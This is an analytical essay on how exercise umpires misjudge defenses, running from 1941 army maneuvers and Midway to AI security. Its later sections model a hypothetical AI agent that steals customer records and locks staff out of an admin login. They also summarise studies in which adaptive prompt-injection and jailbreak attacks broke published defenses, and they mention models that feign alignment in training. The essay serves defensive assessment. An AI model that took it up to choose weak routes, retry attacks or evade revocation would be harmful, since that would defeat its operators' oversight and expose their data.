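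These rules deliberately favored the defender, to correct for umpires who favored the attacker. The warning is unusual evidence that umpires underrate defenses, because in it the Army identified the direction of the bias and compared umpires' rulings with real fighting, presumably in the First World War. But the Army did not say how often umpires wrongly let attackers through, so nobody can tell whether requiring a two-to-one ratio corrected the bias, fell short, or went too far.

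Other rules in the manual helped different sides:

| Situation | Ruling | Side it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry are within 100 yards of an enemy tank | Their fire against opposing infantry counts as zero | Attackers with tanks |
| Tanks charge an antitank gun that opens fire at 500 yards or more | Three vehicles are out of action for each gun | Antitank guns |
| Machine guns and cannon support a tank attack | Antitank guns suffer no losses from this fire | Antitank guns |
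| Defenders claim a minefield but have laid no practice mines | No effect | Attackers |
| Engineers claim to have blown up a bridge | It counts only if they simulated the work in detail | Attackers |
| A tank or antitank gun is out of action | It may return the next day | Neither |

The bridge rule shows how an umpire can test part of a defense that nobody can run in full. The Army could not blow up public bridges, but the engineers had to travel to the site with their tools, carry wooden blocks in place of explosives, and stay for as long as the real job would take. To cross there, the enemy had to build an actual replacement nearby. The umpire could see whether the engineers arrived in time, but still had to assume that the explosives would have worked.

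### Guns that tanks could destroy only by overrunning them

The manual credited antitank guns with much greater effectiveness, without proof. Its original version counted cannon of every size, and even the .50-caliber machine gun, as effective against armored vehicles. If a gun opened fire on charging tanks at 500 yards or more, the manual credited it with knocking out three of them. A gun that waited until they were closer was credited with two or one. Against tanks that were not charging, a gun was credited with one vehicle a minute at 500 to 1,000 yards and one every half minute at shorter ranges.

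Under the manual's rules, a tank could destroy a gun only by overrunning it, which meant reaching it without first being ruled out of action. The rules credited each gun that opened fire in time with stopping three charging tanks, so four guns would stop 12 and only a thirteenth could get through. A tank moving at 20 miles an hour crosses 500 yards in about 50 seconds. In that time, the rule for tanks that were not charging would have credited each gun with stopping fewer than two. A tank driving straight at a gun is easier to hit, so some penalty for charging makes sense, but the manual gave no evidence for the size of this one.

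The Army's manual acknowledged that supporting fire would destroy some antitank guns in a real attack, but said that these losses would be comparatively small and that umpires had no practical way to determine them. The rule therefore counted the losses as zero. This assumption favors the antitank guns, and although the manual is open about it, it is easy to forget once somebody has added up the results.

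A later amendment was more careful. The 37-mm gun, the Army's standard antitank weapon, now counted against light tanks at up to 1,000 yards and against medium tanks at up to 500. Machine guns mounted on vehicles no longer counted against tanks, though the infantry's heavy .50-caliber guns still counted against light ones. Mortars, cannon and foot soldiers could now silence an antitank gun, but tanks still had to overrun it to destroy it.

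The manual carried the name of Lesley McNair, chief of staff at the Army's general headquarters. *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* (Gabel, 1985), a history of the Army's antitank forces, shows how strongly McNair believed in antitank guns. In April 1941, he wrote that he had "missed no opportunity to hammer for something real" in antitank defense. In August he ordered three mobile antitank groups created for the autumn maneuvers, and he delivered the official critique after the first maneuver. He thought it wasteful to use a $35,000 tank to destroy another tank when a much cheaper gun could do it.

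McNair issued the rules that would decide whether his favored weapon worked, though that does not prove he chose the numbers or meant them to be generous. The numbers were not extreme for the time. French planners had calculated that ten antitank guns per kilometer of front could cope with fifty tanks, or five per gun. In 1940 the Germans attacked chosen points with up to a hundred tanks per kilometer, so France's defeat did not show whether a gun could handle five.

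### 844 tanks in six days

McNair called the success of antitank defense "an outstanding feature" of the September maneuvers in Louisiana, and gave most of the credit to the guns. Officers in the Armored Force, which commanded the Army's tanks, replied that the rule book overrated 37-mm guns and .50-caliber machine guns. Only one battalion from the mobile groups that McNair had created took part in a major antitank action, and ordinary divisions' own guns accounted for the vast majority of tanks ruled destroyed.

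In the Carolinas in November, the tanks did even worse. During one six-day exercise, two armored divisions lost 844 tanks, 82 more than their full strength, which was possible because tanks put out of action returned at midnight and could be lost again. The losses averaged about 141 tanks a day, or 18 percent of the full force. That is still very heavy, but someone who hears only the total might think antitank guns had wiped out both divisions.

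On November 20, an armored regiment was stranded miles behind enemy lines near Albemarle, North Carolina. A force built around antitank guns attacked its camp at 6:15 in the morning and covered every escape route. The regiment had no infantry, so its tanks charged the guns, and under the rules they lost.

After the maneuvers, Jacob Devers, the head of the Armored Force, said, "We were licked by a set of umpire rules." One observer instead attributed the antitank units' success to piecemeal armored attacks, and several noted that the tanks had too little infantry with them. The Armored Force seems to have accepted much of this criticism, because it then reorganized its divisions to include more infantry.

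Both explanations are probably right, and they reinforce each other. Under the rules, tanks that charged antitank guns took very heavy losses, and tanks without infantry had little choice but to charge. If the amended rules were in force by November, an attacker who brought foot soldiers or mortars could have silenced the guns first. To separate the two causes, someone would have to recalculate the losses in each recorded encounter under rules less generous to the guns, much as Epstein had new umpires rule on his 378 actions. Gabel reports no such calculation. The maneuvers are therefore evidence that the rule book favored antitank guns, though by an unknown amount.

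### Fifty-three battalions

On November 27, 1941, the War Department ordered the creation of 53 tank destroyer battalions, as it now called its antitank units. The dates don't support attributing them to a slanted rule book, because Army planners had already proposed 220 antitank battalions in August, before either set of maneuvers. That many would have taken up about a quarter of the Army's ground fighting units. In October, participants at a meeting in General Marshall's office suggested activating 63 of them immediately.

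The Army did not follow the rulings closely. The umpires had credited most of the destroyed tanks in Louisiana to guns that belonged to the divisions. Yet in December the War Department took the antitank battalions from the divisions and put them under central control, in line with McNair's preference for mobile reserves. The rulings seem to have reinforced a decision senior officers were already making, and to have protected the antitank forces from the criticism that led the Armored Force to change.

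Some features of the exercises may have carried over into doctrine. Gabel thinks the victory at Albemarle probably became the model for tank destroyer operations. The 1942 field manual described enemy tanks advancing in large masses at top speed and overrunning antitank guns, as American tanks had done in 1941. German armored divisions, in contrast, combined tanks with infantry and artillery. If American tanks charged guns partly because the rules gave them no other way to destroy one, then an umpire rule helped shape how the Army expected enemy tanks to fight.

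In combat, field commanders largely refused to use tank destroyers as the doctrine prescribed. They broke up the battalions and gave them other jobs, which the crews did with what Gabel calls "a surprising degree of success." He considers the doctrine fundamentally flawed because its creators misunderstood how tanks worked with other arms. Denny (2003), in *The Evolution and Demise of U.S. Tank Destroyer Doctrine*, disagrees. He argues that by the time the Americans met them, the Germans had heavier tanks and few of the large armored formations the doctrine anticipated, and that commanders sensibly adapted.

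Neither account tests the rule that each gun stops three tanks. The closest evidence is the Army's decision in November 1942 to replace the 37-mm gun with 75-mm guns in its self-propelled tank destroyer battalions, because small antitank guns no longer seemed to matter much in the European war. This suggests that the umpires of 1941 overrated the 37-mm gun as a defense against the tanks it would actually face, though they may have been right about the light American tanks used in the exercises.

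### Midway and Millennium Challenge

The most famous overruled umpire is Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese naval officer in the wargame before the Battle of Midway. He and Mitsuo Fuchida described the game in their 1955 book *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*. When American planes bombed the Japanese carriers in the game, Okumiya rolled dice and got nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game. About a month later, American dive bombers destroyed both ships at Midway.

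For the kind of attack Okumiya was ruling on, Ugaki's three hits were closer to what happened in the real battle than the nine from the dice, although people usually tell the episode as the story of a correct warning that an admiral suppressed. The planes in the game were land-based. In the real battle, some fifty planes from Midway island attacked the Japanese fleet on the morning of June 4, and none hit a carrier. The dive bombers that destroyed the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* came from American carriers.

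Judging by one morning's fighting, the original ruling underrated the fleet's defenses and the biased correction improved it. One morning is weak evidence, and the account comes partly from the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. Ugaki may also have had no good reason for the number three, because someone who always favors the home side will be right whenever that side's defense works.

Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation, has a similar reputation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. In the simulation, Red's surprise attack with missiles and small boats sank 16 American warships, including an aircraft carrier. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, brought the ships back and continued. Van Riper objected that the staff then made Red expose its air defenses and forbade it to fire on aircraft carrying Blue's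 troops. He gave up command of Red during the exercise and later complained that the organizers had scripted a Blue victory.

Bringing the ships back was defensible. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving a force killed on the first day was better than wasting the remaining days. The Army had revived its tanks every midnight in its 1941 exercises for the same reason. The restrictions on Red are harder to defend, at least if anyone meant to cite Blue's victory as evidence. In its own report, the command acknowledged that the staff had eventually constrained Red so much that the end was scripted and Blue was sure to win.

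That supports Van Riper's main complaint and shows a bias toward Blue in the later part of the exercise, but it does not show that his opening attack would have worked. The missiles got through in a computer model, and no real ship tried to shoot them down. The model may have underrated the fleet's defenses or represented them accurately. The popular version of the story dismisses Blue's success as a fraud but accepts Red's as fact, even though the ruling behind Red's success was unverified.

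Clear cases of underrated defenses are scarce. The Army's 1941 warning is the most direct evidence, and Okumiya's nine hits are a possible example. Rubel describes how others could arise without anyone noticing. He imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters, are sunk. In one, the umpires pay close attention to the ships' defenses. The other is about command and control, so the umpires concentrate on how staffs handle reports. An analyst who combined the two games would find an apparent weakness in the ship, although only one had examined its defenses closely.

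### Why remembered failures cannot give an error rate

Weuve and colleagues began their catalog by recalling games that had gone wrong. Rubel had listed five types of failure, Downes-Martin expanded the list fourfold, and the group settled on 21. They then decided that working from memory had serious limits, so they went through the parts of a game, from its objectives to its audience, and asked how each could fail. The second method is better for finding possible failures, but neither can measure how often rulings are wrong.

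An error rate is the number of wrong rulings divided by the number of rulings that somebody has checked. The failures people remember don't give us either number. Umpires made many decisions with white flags in 1941, but only a few totals and the story of Albemarle survive. Ten famous bad rulings could be ten out of a hundred or ten out of a hundred thousand. Even famous rulings, such as Ugaki's, may not be errors.

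Known cases may also overrepresent rulings that favored the home side before a disaster, and leave out many less visible errors in both directions. People retell the Midway game because Japan lost the battle. Had Japan won, hardly anyone would care that the *Kaga* was returned to the game after being sunk. Millennium Challenge became a scandal because a general protested in public. If a facilitator wrongly rules that a company's defense works, the mistake will probably never become a story unless a real attacker later tries the same thing.

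Collecting more games does not necessarily help. Rubel describes a large military organization that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up in different wargames. In practice, the organization was collecting senior experts' comments, and the same experts tended to attend game after game, so one with a fixed opinion could produce what looked like repeated confirmation. To estimate a real error rate, someone would have to choose which rulings to check before knowing how they turned out, and then find out what the defenses do.

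## Why attack and defense are credited differently

An umpire can rule sensibly and impartially on every action and still reach a badly wrong result, because the result also depends on how the rulings are combined. In a typical exercise, the umpire rules once that a defense works, and everyone then treats it as working for the rest of the day. This overrates the defense, because a real one has to hold against many attempts, on whichever route the attacker prefers, and often depends on the same staff and systems as the defenses next to it. Scenarios can also overrate the attacker by assuming, without a ruling, that the attacker succeeds at several steps where a real one might fail.

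Arithmetic on assumed odds can show how large these mistakes are and which side they help, but not how often umpires make them, which nobody seems to have counted.

### Three layers and one login

Suppose the company has three ways to stop the AI agent that is copying its customer records. It can revoke the agent's credentials, block traffic to the outside server, or shut down the machine the agent runs on. The facilitator judges each defense 90 percent effective. If the defenses fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another, the probability that all three fail and the attack gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

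Now suppose that all three require the same administrator login, and that 5 percent of the time the agent has already locked the staff out of it. The chance that the attack gets through becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051

or about 5.1 percent, roughly fifty times as high. A fourth defense that needed the same login would barely change this. Nor does it matter much whether the facilitator had already allowed for the login in the 10 percent failure rate, since the answer would still be about 5 percent. In that case all three rulings would be exactly right. The mistake would lie in multiplying them, and the login would never come up for a ruling, because it is nobody's action.

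AI companies rely heavily on defense in depth, which means using several defenses in case one fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. For example, a system that learned early in training to feign good behavior might get past all three. Dung and Mai acknowledge that this analysis is tentative, and because it rests on argument, it is more like a set of rulings than a measurement.

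In practice, a single event can defeat several safeguards at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The accident defeated three of the mechanisms, and only the last one held.

Researchers have measured how often supposedly separate software safeguards fail together. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write their own versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared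 with about 115 expected by chance. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Redundancy still cut errors by a factor of three, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs voting on each answer. But independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have averaged less than one error per group of three, so someone who multiplied the odds would have expected a reduction by a factor of about a thousand. Ron and colleagues compared every output with a reference program, so these figures measure error against a known result, though the errors were made by programs, not umpires.

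A company that uses AI to build, defend and test its systems may have a similar problem. According to research that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarizes, different AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Buying the monitoring system from a different vendor may therefore provide less independence than it appears to.

### An attacker who tries again

If an attack works 2 percent of the time, an umpire who rules that it fails will be right about 98 tries in 100. But an attacker who can make 50 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

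1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

or 64 percent. A program can make 50 tries in a few minutes. In a tabletop exercise, the attacker usually tries once, because the facilitator has to get through the rest of the scenario before lunch.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and in this case the dependence helps the defender. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. Presumably some targets were much harder than others, so an attacker who had failed many times was probably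 facing a hard one. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger of repeated attempts, but an umpire who considers only the 4.7 percent understates it by much more.

Developers often publish only a success rate for single attempts, or no rate at all. When VentureBeat compared four AI developers in mid-2026, only Anthropic showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts.

A long run of failed attacks is only partly reassuring. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were independent, the success rate for that kind of attempt is probably below 1 in 2,000. Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated method might get through. The 6,000 failures are evidence about attackers like those who tried,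 and an adaptive attacker, who studies the defense first, may not resemble them.

### The route the attacker picks

Suppose there are three routes to the customer database, and the company's defenses stop 95, 90 and 60 percent of attacks on them. An attacker who picks a route at random will be stopped about 82 percent of the time, which is the average of the three. An attacker who knows the defenses will take the weakest route and succeed 40 percent of the time. If the company raises the best defense from 95 to 99 percent, the average improves, but this attacker still succeeds 40 percent of the time.

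The order of moves matters because the defender has to commit first. But in a tabletop exercise, the facilitator often writes the attack weeks in advance and may choose a route the company has prepared for. The exercise then credits the whole system after testing only one route. If the attacker could try all three routes, with independent results and no penalty for failing, at least one attempt would succeed 49 percent of the time.

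Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, make the same point using the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an attacker can go around it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

Averages can hide equally large differences between uses of one AI model. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. An average of the two settings would describe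 neither, and an attacker with a choice would pick the graphical interface.

Rating a system by its weakest route can be too harsh, because it assumes the attacker knows which route is weakest. An outsider may have to guess, and the true risk is then between the average and the worst case. The risk from an AI agent that has worked inside the company's systems for months is probably closer to the worst case.

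### Ten minutes, counted from when

A response works only if detection, decision and action together take less time than the attack. The head of security promised to revoke the agent's credentials within ten minutes, but those ten minutes probably cover only the action.

Suppose the plan allows five minutes for someone to notice the alarm, five for a manager to approve the shutdown and ten for the revocation. The response should then take 20 minutes, five fewer than the agent needs to copy the records. But on one night in five the manager is slow to answer the phone, and approval takes 15 minutes. The response then takes 30 minutes, and the agent copies all the records. The average response time is 22 minutes, which is still less than 25. A facilitator who compares the averages will rule that the defense works, although it fails a fifth of the time.

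Nuclear security specialists have a standard way to rate protection on paper that takes timing into account. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines it as

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that enough guards arrive to confront the intruders before they finish. Neutralization means that the guards then stop them by capturing them, killing them or making them flee. The critical detection point is the last point on a route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to interrupt the intruders, so analysts ignore every sensor beyond it when they assess interruption.

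Imagine a route with three sensors:

| Sensor | Chance of detecting the intruders | Time they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 10 minutes |
| Door | 80% | 6 minutes |
| Vault | 90% | 2 minutes |

If the guards need five minutes to arrive, an alarm at the fence or the door is early enough, but one at the vault is too late. Provided the sensors work independently, the chance that at least one of those first two detects the intruders is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90 percent. If the guards win 80 percent of confrontations, the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If the guards need seven minutes, only the fence alarm is early enough. With the same sensors and guards, the chance of interrupting the intruders then falls to 50 percent and the effectiveness to 40 percent.

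The rating thus depends heavily on the response time, yet the simplest software in the Sandia course treats this as "a reliable time taken from response plans." A fuller version allows for variation and for the chance that the alarm never reaches the guards. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in 2025 by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, suggests timing the guards and marking the result as a pass or fail against the security plan. Pass rates do not appear to be public, so there is no good figure for whether plans usually understate response times, or by how much.

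The formula has other weaknesses. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if both describe the same attack. One shortcut was to calculate interruption for a route, take neutralization from a crude model of numbers and weapons, and multiply the two. Sandia's slides call this "now-discredited". By the time of the slides, analysts were supposed to work out a detailed scenario and simulate it. The analysis also covers only the kinds of attacker that the authorities have told the site to expect. It depends on expert judgment throughout, because experts choose the scenarios and the data and interpret the results. The IAEA recommends models where direct testing would be unsafe, destructive or too expensive, and accepts expert judgment where data are missing. Companies judge their defenses instead of running them for much the same reasons.

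In the credential example, the defense needs both interruption and neutralization to work. Interruption means that staff revoke the credentials before the copying is finished. Neutralization means that revocation ends all of the agent's access, including any open sessions and any second set of credentials. A facilitator who debates only whether ten minutes is fast enough has ruled on interruption and assumed that neutralization is certain. If each is 80 percent likely, the defense works 64 percent of the time.

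The formula fits data theft imperfectly because it counts an attack as a success only when the intruders complete their mission. Unlike thieves stopped at a vault door, who leave with nothing, an agent stopped after 20 of its 25 minutes may already have most of the records.

### Attacks that need five steps to work

An attack can also fail in ways that an exercise leaves out. Suppose the agent must find the credentials, log in, locate the customer records, copy them without triggering an automatic limit, and reach an outside server. If an umpire judges each step 80 percent likely to succeed, each ruling on its own favors the attacker. But if the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

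Many exercises begin after these steps, when the staff are told that the copying is under way. This amounts to ruling that every earlier step succeeded. That is sensible for training, since staff can't practice responding to an attack that failed at login. But if revocation fails, the report should present the result as what happens once an agent has got that far. A board member who reads that "an agent could steal the customer database" may mistake a one-in-three chance for a certainty. Sandia's course warns analysts about a similar error: attackers must complete the whole mission, not just defeat one component.

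Multiplying the steps' success rates can also make an attack look too hard. If the agent can try each step twice, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, its chance at each step rises from 80 to 96 percent, and its chance of completing all five rises from 33 to 82 percent. The better estimate is 33 percent if the first failure triggers an alarm and a lockout, and 82 percent if nobody is watching for failures.

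Long attacks also give the defender more opportunities to notice them. If the staff have a 30 percent chance of noticing each step, the agent completes all five steps unnoticed only 17 percent of the time. But the staff have to notice the attack early enough to respond. If only the first three steps leave time for a response, the agent avoids timely detection 34 percent of the time.

### Whether the attacker needs to succeed only once

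Security specialists often say that the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must succeed every time. This is true when the attacker can retry freely or choose among routes, and gets everything from one success. But if an attack takes five steps and any alarm ends the attempt, the defender needs to detect only one step.

Scholars similarly disagree about whether cyber conflict favors offense or defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, finds that they lean toward offense but have reached no consensus.

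Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the answer can change as both sides invest more. In their model, attacker and defender search the same software for flaws, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. If there are N flaws in total, and the attacker finds A and the defender D, the expected number of useful flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

for A and D up to N. With ten flaws and equal effort, that number first rises and then falls. The last column below adds the chance that the attacker has at least one useful flaw, assuming that each side finds exactly the stated number at random.

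| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected flaws useful to the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Greater effort on both sides eventually reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use. But if the attacker needs only one, the attacker keeps the advantage until the defender has found nearly all of them. Even when the defender has found nine flaws out of ten, an equally diligent attacker has a 90 percent chance of having found the tenth.

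The model is a theoretical argument. It assumes that neither side's discoveries make the other's more likely and that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. It also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, though companies can take months to install a fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds under some more realistic assumptions. They also note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. Correlation between two defenses, by contrast, hurts the defender.

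One flaw is rarely enough to complete an operation. Slayton (2017) accepts in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that complex software gives attackers an advantage, because defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first. But defenders have full access to their own systems and can check software before releasing it. Slayton attributes most successful attacks to poor management by defenders and to attackers' relatively simple goals. Making a machine fail in a particular way costs far more than breaking into an information system.

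Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, but the attackers also had to learn how Iran ran its centrifuges, which probably required spies. Slayton estimates that the operation cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. This is one case, and outsiders can only estimate the costs. Both governments valued the outcome at much more than they spent, so the expense would not necessarily have deterred the attackers.

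Slayton concludes that the balance can be assessed only for a specific operation between specific opponents, and the same is true of rulings. Copying customer records is one of the cheaper operations in Slayton's range. The agent already works inside the company, needs no knowledge of centrifuges, and can probably retry, so the saying fits this case fairly well. If the agent had to alter the company's accounts for months without anyone noticing, one alarm could undo all its work, and a facilitator who let it succeed each month without a ruling would be far too generous.

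## What happened when defenses judged sound were attacked

Nobody seems to have taken a large set of defenses that exercise umpires had credited and attacked them to see which ones failed. The closest substitutes are cases in which others, such as developers or regulators, declared a defense sound before attackers or a real emergency tested it. Those judgments can be checked against what happened, but the people who made them were not umpires, and most knew more about the defense than an umpire usually does.

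Failure rates range from zero for one output filter to 100 percent for some groups of AI defenses, with guards at American nuclear plants at about 6 percent. Much of the variation comes from how the testers chose the defenses and what they let the attackers do.

### AI defenses that had reported almost no failures

A jailbreak gets an AI model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections usually come with an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of these defenses, most of which were originally published with rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense broke all 12 and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

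The original results were accurate for the attacks they covered. When Nasr and colleagues ran a benchmark's fixed attacks against two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1 percent succeeded. An automated attacker that kept revising its attempts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against each. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose to 96 percent, from the 2 percent its developers had reported. The lowest rate in the retests was 71 percent, against PIGuard, a program that screens text for injections.

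The developers had run their defenses and seen them stop attacks from earlier research. They wrongly assumed that the same defenses would also stop an attacker who had studied them. An umpire who credits a filter because its vendor reports a 99 percent block rate makes the same mistake.

Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, including extra instructions, special training and separate filters. That was a sensible way to show that the problem is general, but the sample wasn't random. A team trying to show that published evaluations mislead people also has little reason to feature a defense it can't break. Breaking all 12 is strong evidence that claims of near-zero attack success deserve suspicion, but weaker evidence about what share of all published defenses would fail.

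In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defenses for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, at a leading machine-learning conference. They took every accepted defense said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except those backed by a mathematical proof. They broke six of the nine completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they examined, although the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. These results are old and concern a different technology. But the 2018 team chose its list by a rule and not by what it could break, so its seven out of nine is closer to a true failure rate than the later 12 out of 12.

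The studies' results can't simply be added together, because the studies often test the same defenses. Nasr and colleagues reached 100 percent attack success against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes another team's retest that also reached 100 percent, against both of the models released with that defense. The second result makes the first more believable but doesn't add another defense to the number broken. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues retested eight published defenses against prompt injection in 2025 and exceeded 50 percent attack success against every one.

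### AI defenses that held, or partly held

Some defenses have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets the model had been told to keep. It revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was an output filter, which used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

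If those attacks had been independent, the true leak rate would probably be below 1 in 5,000. They were not independent, because a single attacker was learning as it went. In one respect that makes the result more impressive, since the attacker could build on its earlier attempts and still found no weakness. However, the task probably suited the defense, because code can search an answer for a known secret much more easily than it can recognize any piece of any customer's record in whatever form an agent sends it.

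The word "filter" also covers very different defenses. Four of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were filters too, but they used AI models to decide whether text looked suspicious. A facilitator who hears only that the company "filters the agent's output" can't tell whether the filter resembles the one that stopped 15,000 attacks or the ones that failed most of the time.

A related group of defenses uses fixed rules, such as a ban on contacting unknown servers, to allow or block an agent's actions, whatever the model has been persuaded to attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing these defenses against an attacker who knows the rules. It proposes a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, and measures both how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent can still do.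 In June 2026, the paper said it was unknown whether these defenses would fail as the earlier ones had.

Models themselves now resist many strong attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66 percent of attacks when the attacker could use its full query budget. The same model was also the strongest attacker. A failure rate of 34 percent is far too high for an agent that can reach a customer database. It is well below the rates above 90 percent in the 2025 retests, but the tests differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

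### Mock assaults and covert tests

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the security plans of nuclear plants and then arranges for a mock attack force to test them. Its inspectors visit each site every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives results for 33 mock assaults in 2025. The defense was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. "Marginal" means that the guards stopped the attackers after they had destroyed some, but not all, of what they needed to destroy to cause a disaster.

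Two failures in 33 exercises is 6 percent, but with so few exercises, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent. Earlier results suggest it is low, since the NRC counted only eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025 and never more than two in a year. The trade magazine POWER reported that guards failed to protect their targets in one of 23 exercises in 2014.

These are the best-selected cases in this section because inspectors test every site in turn, whether or not anyone suspects a weakness. The attack is also fairly demanding. Inspectors walk the site, study the guards' positions and hold tabletop drills around a model of the plant. They then write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

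The NRC can also class an exercise as indeterminate if the guards win by doing something that is not in their plan or training, since such a win is poor evidence that the plan works. Few exercises account for this kind of false credit. A company could apply the same rule if the ten-minute revocation succeeds only because an engineer happened to be working late.

Some of the defense still depends on rulings. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons and explosives, and the attackers only pretend to destroy the plant's safety systems. But the exercise does test whether guards notice the attack, reach their positions and coordinate under pressure, which participants in a tabletop exercise would have to imagine.

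Airport screening has a much worse record. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The Transportation Security Administration had trained the screeners and approved their procedures. The full results were secret, so outsiders can't tell how the teams chose the airports or how hard the items were to find.

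These results don't establish that nuclear guards are better than airport screeners, a comparison POWER drew at the time, because the two groups were tested under different conditions. Nuclear plants know when the mock assault will happen, because they must put a second guard force on duty for it while the regular one keeps protecting the site. The screeners did not know they were being tested, and they were looking for a rare object among ordinary luggage, while the guards were waiting for an attack. Surprise assaults on nuclear plants might produce more than two failures in 33, and screeners told to expect a mock bomb would presumably find more of them.

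The nuclear figures may soon become harder to interpret. In April 2026 the NRC voted for changes that keep the program's basic goals at about half the cost, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the agency plans to stop conducting the exercises itself and instead observe one run by each plant's operator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized the decision as the end of an independent inspection program that Congress had required after September 11. Whether or not security suffers, a drop in failures after the change could result from easier exercises.

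### Defended military networks

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has Red Teams attack working military networks, often during major exercises. Assessors also judge the networks' defenses without running them, by checking whether they comply with security standards. In fiscal year 2014, according to DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*, compliance exceeded 85 percent overall. The same networks' defenses generally held up poorly against dedicated attacks, even though the Red Teams portrayed attackers with only beginner or intermediate skills. A network can meet most of the standards and still have a weak password, which could be enough to let an attacker in.

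US Transportation Command was an exception. Its defenders quickly detected an intermediate-level attack and stopped it from affecting the command's missions. DOT&E describes this as one of the few times any such command had done so, and credits strong passwords, hardened public servers, regular reviews of network logs and good reporting of incidents.

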